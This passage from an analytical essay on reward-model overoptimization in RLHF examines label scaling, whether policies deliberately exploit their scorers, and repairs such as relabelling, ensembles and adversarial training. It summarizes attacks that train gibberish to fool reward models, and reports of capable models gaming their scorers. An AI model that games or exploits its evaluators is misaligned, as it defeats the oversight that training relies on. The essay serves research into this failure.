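| 10,000 | 3.26 | 5.3 nats |
| 100,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 nats |

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order. This holds even when labelers make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, although the constant is smaller.

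They tested the dependence on *M* with a simulated judge, as in 2022, but with newer models. A 70B reward model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 of those labels. For each proxy, they found the highest true score that best-of-*n* reached with *n* up to 8,192. For ten versions of the 0.6B proxy, a curve in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*.

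The results clearly show that more labels bring diminishing returns, but they support the exact formula less firmly. Plain log *M* explained 99.0% of the variation for the same ten models, a fit statistically indistinguishable from that of √log *M*, and it fitted slightly better when the 0.6B proxy learned from noisy labels. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

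### Does limited data explain the decline?

The theorems limit how much a policy can gain, so the true score could level off without falling. Aouad and colleagues take the decline as known from earlier work and warn that moving a policy further than the labels support risks overoptimization, but they do not derive the decline.

One step in their proof implies that limited data need not cause a decline. It uses a proxy that scores each response by its posterior mean, which is its expected quality given the labels and the original distribution of quality. A response that no one has compared gets the average score, so optimization does not favor it. With this proxy, the expected true score of any policy based on the labels equals its expected proxy score. A policy allowed to move further can always reach at least as high a proxy score, so the expected true score rises and then levels off, however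 few labels there are.

A decline therefore requires a proxy that makes poor use of its labels. A neural network trained on pairwise choices may extrapolate a weak pattern and rate an unfamiliar output very highly instead of giving it an average score, as the robot's reward model did for extreme speeds. If such mistakes occurred at random across outputs of every quality, strong selection would bring the true score back towards its starting level. The true score would fall below that level only if the overrated outputs were worse than typical ones. This is plausible for language models because very improbable text is often garbled.

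This restores part of the overfitting reading. A network that makes confident predictions from too little data has overfitted in an everyday sense, and a proxy adjusted for its uncertainty might avoid the decline. But this is not overfitting in the narrow sense, because overconfidence about rare outputs can leave the held-out loss almost unchanged, as the nonsense phrase did, and Aouad and colleagues trained each proxy for a single pass, which limits memorization. The support for Goodhart theory is also limited, because the posterior mean is an imperfect proxy that can be optimized without expected harm.

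Their scaling law describes only the highest true score each proxy reaches, so it can't be used to work out how the number of labels affects the decline at larger *n*. But they also plotted full best-of-*n* curves for 0.6B proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons. Fitting the part of each curve beyond its peak would show whether more labels only delay the fall or also make it shallower.

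## Were the policies attacking the reward model?

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) write in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that the policy in RLHF can be viewed as an adversary that "actively tries to exploit the reward model's limited robustness". This could mean only that training finds outputs the reward model overrates. It could also mean that the policy works against the reward model on purpose, which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence.

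### Two meanings of "adversarial"

An adversarial example requires only a model that makes a mistake and a search that finds it. A person trying phrases by hand, a program that swaps words, and reinforcement learning can all do the searching, whatever the intent behind it and even if there is none.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent whose goals differ from the designer's. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two groups. In "adversarial misalignment", the agent already has its own goal and pursues it knowing which measure the designer will use. In a "cobra effect", the designer rewards the agent according to the measure, and the agent's response spoils the measure. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

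*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, draws a similar line. It says an AI system is likely to exploit a helper model when, for example, the helper supplies the system's training signal, or when the system has gained situational awareness, meaning it understands what it is and how people are using it. A reward model always supplies a training signal in RLHF, so adversarial examples are a risk from the start. Deliberate exploitation would also need something like situational awareness.

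### A policy with no model of its scorer

A language model can be trained with a reward model without containing any representation of it. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely. The language model's input never includes the score.

Training can still find the reward model's worst mistake without any part of the process planning to. In the earlier invented example, good answers score 1 and make up almost half of the outputs, while one output in 10,000 contains a nonsense phrase and scores 5. Suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by e^(0.1 × score) and then rescales. The ratio of nonsense answers to good ones then grows by a factor of about 1.5 per update. The nonsense answers start out about 5,000 times rarer, so they overtake the good ones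 after 22 updates. Real training works from samples, so it must sample the phrase at least once for this to happen.

The nonsense answer is an adversarial example, and the training algorithm did the searching. Whether this is also adversarial Goodhart is less clear. The policy has no knowledge of the designer's measure, which rules out adversarial misalignment. But Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "non-causal cobra effect", in which the designer adds the measure *M* to the agent's original goal *G*₀:

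$$G_1 = G_0 + M$$

The agent then selects for this new goal, which causes extremal effects or makes regressional ones worse. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes something of nearly the same form. We can rewrite the average penalized reward as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + r(x, y)\right] + \beta H(\pi)$$

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. The first term favours text that the starting policy was likely to write, so it plays the part of *G*₀, and the reward model's score plays the part of *M*.

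The match is only formal. The expression describes what the training algorithm maximizes, and the resulting policy need not pursue that sum, or any goal at all. If training on a score were enough to make a policy an agent with a goal, every reinforcement learning experiment discussed so far would be a case of adversarial Goodhart, and the label would be uninformative. The label is more useful when reserved for a policy that represents the score and the designers' goal as different things and acts on the difference.

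The Atari agents of 2018 come a little closer to this than the language model does, because they chose actions by estimating future reward, which meant predicting the reward model's output. But they had no separate estimate of the game score to compare that prediction with, so they could not distinguish an exploit from good play.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of system should behave differently as they become more capable. A cook who learned her trade from a critic's ratings may have come to care about good food or about the ratings. Only a cook who cares about ratings has a reason to look for dishes the critic overrates, and she will find more of them as she learns about the critic. Likewise, an AI system that chooses whichever plan it expects an evaluator to rate highest is searching for adversarial inputs, and more intelligence makes the search stronger. A system that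 was merely shaped by evaluations need not search for them.

There are reasonable objections to such a sharp distinction. A goal that designers instil directly can also differ from what they wanted, so the size of that difference may matter more than whether the system aims at an evaluation. Exploitation is also most worrying when the evaluator never changes, and one that keeps learning might correct some exploits.

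In principle, researchers could test whether a policy pursued high scores or had only acquired habits by replacing the reward model and describing the new one to the policy, without further training. Only a policy that pursued high scores would adapt. The language models of 2020 and 2022 received only the text of their task, so they had no information about a reward model to adapt to.

### Evidence against strategic manipulation

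Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their results because they judged their models "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", though they reported no test of this. They thought future systems might be capable enough, and that their formulas might then break down, perhaps abruptly.

Best-of-*n* provides better evidence. The policy received no feedback from the reward model and never changed, so strategy can't explain the decline in true scores under that method. Strategy might still have contributed under reinforcement learning, but proxy and true scores were related in a similar way under both methods, which suggests that any contribution was small.

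The 6B policy did no more damage than the 1.2B policy, which supports the same conclusion, though a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence. The 6B policy was also closer to its starting point after the same number of training steps, and there was no sign that it used the feedback more efficiently.

Some of the outputs are also hard to explain as a strategy for keeping human approval, since any reader would reject the most optimized summaries from 2020. Trial and error explains the robot hand's fake grasp well enough, even though it fooled people and so looks more like deception. Training reinforced whatever movement the judges preferred.

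### Were they adversarial examples?

A more modest claim is that optimization found adversarial examples because the reward models were small. Several results fit this claim. The reward models of 2020 rated ordinary summaries almost as well as people did, yet an early model of the same kind gave high scores to garbled ones. The sentiment classifier of 2019 also rewarded gibberish. Live labels, which work much like adversarial training, prevented lasting exploitation in Atari. In 2022, larger reward models were harder to exploit.

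Other results fit the attack explanation badly. Labelers liked the copied summaries and the fake grasp, so these were not adversarial examples by the usual definition. Optimizing ROUGE also made summaries worse, even though ROUGE is a formula rather than a network. In the formula for best-of-*n*, the loss begins with the first few draws, much too early for a search to be finding rare weak spots.

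Another possible explanation is that the reward model's errors were smoother, covering a broad range of behavior. The spinning robot arm, for instance, would have earned too much reward for any sufficiently fast movement. Adversarial examples are more isolated, in that most equally unfamiliar inputs receive sensible scores.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, came close to comparing optimized outputs with unoptimized ones that were equally unfamiliar to the reward model, which would tell the two explanations apart. Their main target was an 8B reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer. They used reinforcement learning to train an attack model to produce meaningless text that scored highly, and compared this text with random tokens and with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.

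| Text | Average score | How often it beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| The attack model's gibberish before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| The attack model's gibberish after training | 43.78 | 100% |

Unfamiliar text usually received a low score, so unfamiliarity alone did not fool the reward model. The highest and lowest scores among eight random sequences for the same prompt differed by about 1.8 points on average. If the scores are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.6, which puts GPT-5's average score more than 30 standard deviations above random text. No feasible number of random draws would close that gap, but reinforcement learning did because the attack model received a score for every attempt and could build on small improvements.

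In another version of the attack, Zhang and colleagues scored openings of different lengths from the gibberish. Openings of up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average, but the score jumped from about 7 to more than 30 as the length increased from 1,792 to 2,048 tokens. This looks more like an isolated region of high scores than a steady trend, although training had rewarded only whole responses and so had not selected for openings that scored well on their own.

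The texts are not perfectly matched. Unlike the random tokens, the trained gibberish repeats fragments, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how far each was from the reward model's training data. Still, adversarial examples explain the result much more easily than a general tendency of the reward model to overrate unfamiliar text.

### Ordinary training and targeted attacks

That attack started from scrambled text that an ordinary policy would almost never write. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025) tested whether ordinary optimization also reaches such weak spots. They copied the simulated-judge design of 2022, with a 70B gold model and 8B proxies. Their attack trained a policy to write answers that one proxy scored above average and a second proxy scored very low. They counted an answer as a severe failure when its proxy score was above the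 starting policy's average but its gold score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below.

The targeted attack produced severe failures on all 128 test prompts. A policy trained against the proxy for three times the optimal duration produced them on 1.3%, and its answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Ordinary overoptimization was mostly mild in this experiment and seldom reached the reward model's worst flaws, although the run lasted only 150 steps. The 2020 summarizer, which moved much further from its starting point, ended up writing garbled text.

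The two proxies in this experiment were trained on the same comparisons in a different order, yet the attack reliably found answers on which they disagreed. Gaps in the data cannot fully explain these errors, which must also depend on chance differences in training. The attack would miss any mistake that both proxies made, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, so it provides little evidence about errors such as a shared preference for long answers.

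Reward models also make mistakes when nobody is searching for their weaknesses. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote the questions and answers in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing text, introducing typing errors and adding quotation marks. They did not tailor any change to a particular reward model. In the original mathematics questions, the correct answer always gives its result in a box, and the wrong answer always gives it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. The reward models had partly learned to recognize the format, an ordinary case of distribution shift exposing a spurious feature.

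Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This reduced the accuracy it lost on altered versions of difficult chat questions from 16.6 percentage points to 8.7, but its accuracy on the original versions also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Tamber and colleagues tried similar training to defend a 3B reward model against automated attacks, which edited a rejected answer until it scored higher than the preferred one, for up to 512 rounds.

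| Type of edit | Success with ordinary training | After paraphrase training | After combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 92.7% | 62.7% |
| Swaps guided by the reward model's own gradients | 95.3% | 94.0% | 64.7% |
| Plausible substitutions from another language model | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.0% |

Paraphrase training therefore helped with rewording but did almost nothing to stop a thorough search. The studies used different models and data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that handling unfamiliar wording poorly and being vulnerable to search are partly separate weaknesses. Tamber and colleagues also inserted random, unrelated sentences into good answers, which raised the score only 2.3% of the time.

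An edited answer counts as a success whenever it outscores the preferred one, so the success rates may include an occasional plausible substitution that improved the answer. The rates also understate some of the progress because the search budget was large. After combined training, the simple changes needed an average of 276 rounds instead of 98, with failed attacks counted as 512.

### Does the weakness disappear with size?

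Gao and colleagues found that β fell as the proxy grew, and they interpreted this as a smooth improvement in robustness. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly cite them for the opposite trend. If reward models had weak spots only because they were small, today's much larger ones should have few.

Reward models still have many exploitable flaws. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked people to judge about 50 pairs of answers for each. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases against a 27B model, 83% against a 70B model and 79% against a 340B model, which is more than 100 times the size of the largest proxy of 2022. Some high-scoring answers merely repeated the prompt, contained gibberish in the middle of a long text, or had no punctuation. The three models came from different training projects, so these figures do not isolate the effect of size. Wu and colleagues found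 that reward models from 3B to 70B had similar losses from rewording. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative answers and found severe failures in particular categories.

These findings are compatible with the 2022 trend because a larger reward model can make fewer mistakes on the answers that ordinary training reaches and still make mistakes that a targeted search finds. The trend is good evidence that a larger reward model delays overoptimization, but it doesn't show that weak spots disappear.

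Adversarial training helped more directly. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data in each round, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the resulting reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. Tamber and colleagues tested several kinds of attack and found that no method fully protected against any of them.

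### Later models that game their scorers

By 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, and others were reporting models that gamed the systems used to score them. Some of this behaviour may be closer to adversarial Goodhart, because a model that can reason about its task in writing may represent the scorer and the intended task separately. But these reports concern far more capable models, often scored by a program or a set of tests rather than a frozen reward model trained on comparisons. They are not evidence that an Atari agent or a 1.2B language model planned around its scorer between 2017 and 2022, and the early declines can be explained without such planning.

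## Does a successful repair show the failure was ordinary?

Live labels prevented lasting exploitation in Atari, and larger reward models were harder to exploit in the 2022 simulation. Someone who thinks the early failures were ordinary could build an argument on repairs like these:

1. Fresh labels, larger reward models, ensembles and limits on drift all reduce exploitation.
2. A fault that ordinary methods remove was an ordinary fault.
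3. The early results therefore give no support to a special theory of Goodhart effects.

This argument is a reconstruction: researchers defend the first premise and often call the failure overfitting, but none of them seems to have published the whole argument. There is also a gap between the premises, because the first is about reducing exploitation and the second is about removing it. Limiting the policy's drift, for instance, keeps it away from the reward model's errors without correcting any of them. Fresh labels and ensembles change the reward itself, so they are better candidates for removing exploitation.

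### Relabelling in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much fresh labels should help. A policy that moves a distance *d* against one frozen reward model reaches a true score of *d*(α − β log *d*). Suppose researchers split that distance into *k* equal rounds, and before each round they label the current policy's outputs and train a new reward model. One round then gains

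$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

and *k* rounds together give

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Relabelling therefore adds β*d* log *k* to the true score. The new curve peaks at *d* = *k*e^(α/β − 1), which is *k* times as far from the start as before, or *k*² times the KL divergence. With the invented values used earlier for this formula, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the results are:

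| Rounds (*k*) | True score at 7.4 nats | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | True score at the peak | KL divergence where the score returns to zero (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 30 | 2.72 | 218 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 118 | 5.44 | 874 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 473 | 10.87 | 3,494 |

Any fixed number of labelling rounds delays the decline in the true score but does not prevent it. Researchers can avoid the decline by continually adding rounds and stopping each one before the true score peaks, but they then have to keep labelling indefinitely.

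The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so that each new reward model guides the current policy as well as the first guided the starting policy. It also assumes that distances add up, so that *k* rounds of length *d*/*k* take the policy a distance *d* from its start. Gao and colleagues expected the result to fail beyond some number of rounds. The score of 10.87 in the last row of the table suggests why, since it would put the average answer almost eleven standard deviations above the starting policy's. The formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, where every round starts, so with many short rounds it predicts gains that no real policy could achieve.

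The first assumption also settles in advance whether relabelling cures the problem, because if β is positive and never changes, each new reward model is as exploitable as the last. The decline would eventually disappear if β instead shrank towards zero from round to round, and we can only find out which happens by experiment.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran that kind of experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They asked whether repeated relabelling resolves overoptimization or "merely postpones the inevitable exploitation". The judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the judge compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against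 it.

The gap between proxy and true score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the true score became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergences under all three ways of combining the labels, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every design. Wolf and colleagues concluded that complete elimination "remains unattainable", but four rounds with small models are not enough to establish that.

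One of their comparisons helps to separate two ordinary explanations, distribution shift and narrow overfitting. When the reward model was trained only on the newest labels, it had no more labels in the fourth round than in the first, but policies trained against it no longer collapsed at high divergences. Like the 2017 ablation, this result favours distribution shift. However, this condition had four runs while most others had eight, and the newer labels may again have been more informative. Training on the labels from all rounds worked better still, so the number of labels also mattered.

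The experiment also casts doubt on starting each round from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attributed this to a loss of variety in its outputs. Starting partway back towards the earlier policy did better on average, but did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most. New labels can correct the reward model without undoing what the policy has already learned, so researchers need to collect them before the policy overoptimizes severely.

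In theory, relabelling could reach a point where it has nothing left to correct. A reward model is "performatively stable" if optimizing a policy against it, labelling the policy's outputs and retraining on those labels would produce the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs, and they point out that PPO generally violates it. Relabelling may still converge with PPO, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

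### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine the scores. The simplest takes their mean. A second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose five reward models judge a good answer and a nonsense answer, with λ = 0.5:

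| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonsense that fools one model | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Nonsense that fools all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean gives the first nonsense answer the same score as the good one, while both cautious methods reject it. None of the methods rejects a nonsense answer that every model scores highly.

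With a simulated judge, both cautious methods showed no decline in true score under best-of-*n* up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or about 8.4 nats. This held even with a quarter of the labels deliberately reversed, while taking the mean did lead to a decline in that condition. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a penalty 20 times stronger, which noticeably lowered the final true score.

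This is the best evidence for the first premise, but it covers a limited amount of optimization. Best-of-*n* stopped at 8.4 nats and most PPO runs stopped at 3,000 steps, so the results cannot show whether the repair eliminated the decline or only delayed it.

Ensembles worked less well on tasks with human preference data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each version saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same labels, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained version with ensembles built from different ones.

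All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more about optimized outputs. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining ranked a different answer first more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. On Reddit summaries, with the largest of the three sizes, best-of-*n* beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time using a single reward model, 87.3% using an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% using one with separate pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same labels judged these comparisons, so it may have missed errors it shared with the ensembles. Using a separate language model as the judge revealed more exploitation under reinforcement learning.

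### Why reward models share errors

Fine-tuning starts from the features that pretraining produced, and a limited set of comparisons determines only roughly how much weight each feature should get. Reward models with the same pretraining start from identical features. In the first ensemble experiment, the members differed only in the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and in the order of the training data. If the reward models all represent length strongly and a subtler sign of quality weakly, they can all easily learn to rely on length.

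Pretraining the members of an ensemble separately gives them different features, but they still learn from similar text and the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members of even these ensembles shared several errors that a policy could exploit. During reinforcement learning, the dialogue policy used more and more lists, until about half its answers contained one. In the training data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for errors.

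Labelers only slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, but reinforcement learning greatly amplified these preferences. The lists are harder to attribute to the labels, because lists were no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline outputs similar to their training data, but can agree confidently about outputs far from it because they all extrapolate the same way. Penalizing disagreement therefore can't correct errors that all the members share.

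The lead researcher on the 2022 experiments said in a forum discussion that regularization, which simplifies a reward model, helps only if the simplest pattern that fits the labels is also a good one. If it is a bad one, different reward models may well all learn it. None of these methods corrects wrong labels.

### Repairs proposed in 2026

Researchers still treat the problem as open. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) lists the question of when a proxy is safe to optimize "among the most important open problems" in the statistics of RLHF. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), Duan, Rong and colleagues object that ensembles take a lot of compute to train and run, and that corrections for a single bias such as length usually generalize poorly. Their reward model adds up a small number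 of non-negative factors, which is meant to reduce its reliance on accidental correlations.

Other repairs target faults that someone has already found. *HARVE* identifies directions in a reward model's internal representation that are associated with known exploits, then removes them from the weights that produce the final score, without retraining. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The paper fixes this by letting the reward model adapt to the policy's internal states as they change during training, which follows the same logic as live labels.

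Standard repairs can also backfire. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a length penalty and an ensemble of reward models from different families each produced worse answers, according to a judge, than leaving the policy unaudited. Random audits worked better when they were frequent and mild than when they were rare and severe. For example, a fine of 1 on half the answers improved quality, while a fine of 10 on one answer in 20 barely changed it, even though both fines averaged 0.5 per answer.

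All this counts against the claim that the failure was easy to fix. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because an ordinary fault can also be hard to repair. Researchers who propose a new method also have a reason to stress the shortcomings of old ones. Today's reward models are used with more capable policies and harder tasks than those of 2022, so a problem that persists now may not be exactly the one that appeared then.

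### Remedies in the taxonomy itself

The second premise would fail even if a repair worked perfectly. Driving slowly prevents skids on ice and skids from worn tires, so its success doesn't tell us which of the two was to blame. Goodhart theory also recommends repairs of its own. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant listed remedies for each mechanism, and most have a close counterpart in work on reward models:

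| Mechanism | Garrabrant's remedy | Closest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Use a proxy that correlates more tightly with the goal | More labels, a larger reward model |
| Extremal | Use regularization or a quantilizer, and avoid proxy values so high that they lead far from where the proxy was learned | KL penalty, early stopping |
| Causal | Choose among existing cases instead of forcing the proxy up, or find out what causes the goal | Best-of-*n* |
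| Adversarial | Keep the proxy secret from the agent | No standard counterpart |

Fresh labels also fit the second row, because they extend the region in which the proxy was learned. Someone who accepts the taxonomy would therefore have expected most of these repairs to help. Garrabrant was less hopeful about the adversarial case, where he thought secrecy was unlikely to work against a superintelligent opponent.

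A weaker version of the engineering argument still holds despite this objection. Regularization is much older than the taxonomy, and the researchers who tried ensembles took the idea from other work in machine learning, where combining several estimators had made predictions more robust. If engineers can explain the failure and find the repairs without Goodhart theory, the repairs are no reason to adopt it. This does not show that the theory is wrong or that the early results were unrelated to it.

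### Repairs that would favour one side

Defenders of the theory have the opposite problem, because no outcome can count against it if they treat a successful repair as a Goodhart remedy and an unsuccessful one as proof that Goodhart effects persist. Gao and colleagues made a more definite prediction, that repeated relabelling would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. They interpret regressional Goodhart as the part of the gap between proxy and true score that comes from the difference between the proxy's slope and α, so relabelling should leave that part unchanged while reducing the later decline.

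Wolf and colleagues reported a narrowing gap but did not fit α and β separately, so they did not test this. A fair test would keep the number of labels constant, because extra labels could change α for unrelated reasons. Even then, defenders could keep the theory after a bad result by dropping the assumption that α stays constant between rounds. The result can count against the theory only if they commit to that assumption beforehand.

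If the decline returned after relabelling, that would not show which explanation is right, because distribution shift could also bring it back once the policy moved beyond the newly labelled outputs. Testing a repaired reward model against policies of very different ability would be more informative. If a much stronger policy declined at a KL divergence where a weaker one still improved, distance from the labels could not explain the difference, and the result would support the narrower Goodhart theory.

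The strongest evidence for an ordinary explanation would be a repair that kept working, without new labels, under optimization far past the point where the true score originally peaked. The amount of optimization would have to be fixed in advance, and the repaired reward model would have to remain an imperfect proxy, because everyone agrees that optimizing a perfect one does no harm. If the true score then levelled off instead of falling, the original decline would have come from a removable defect in how the reward model used its labels.
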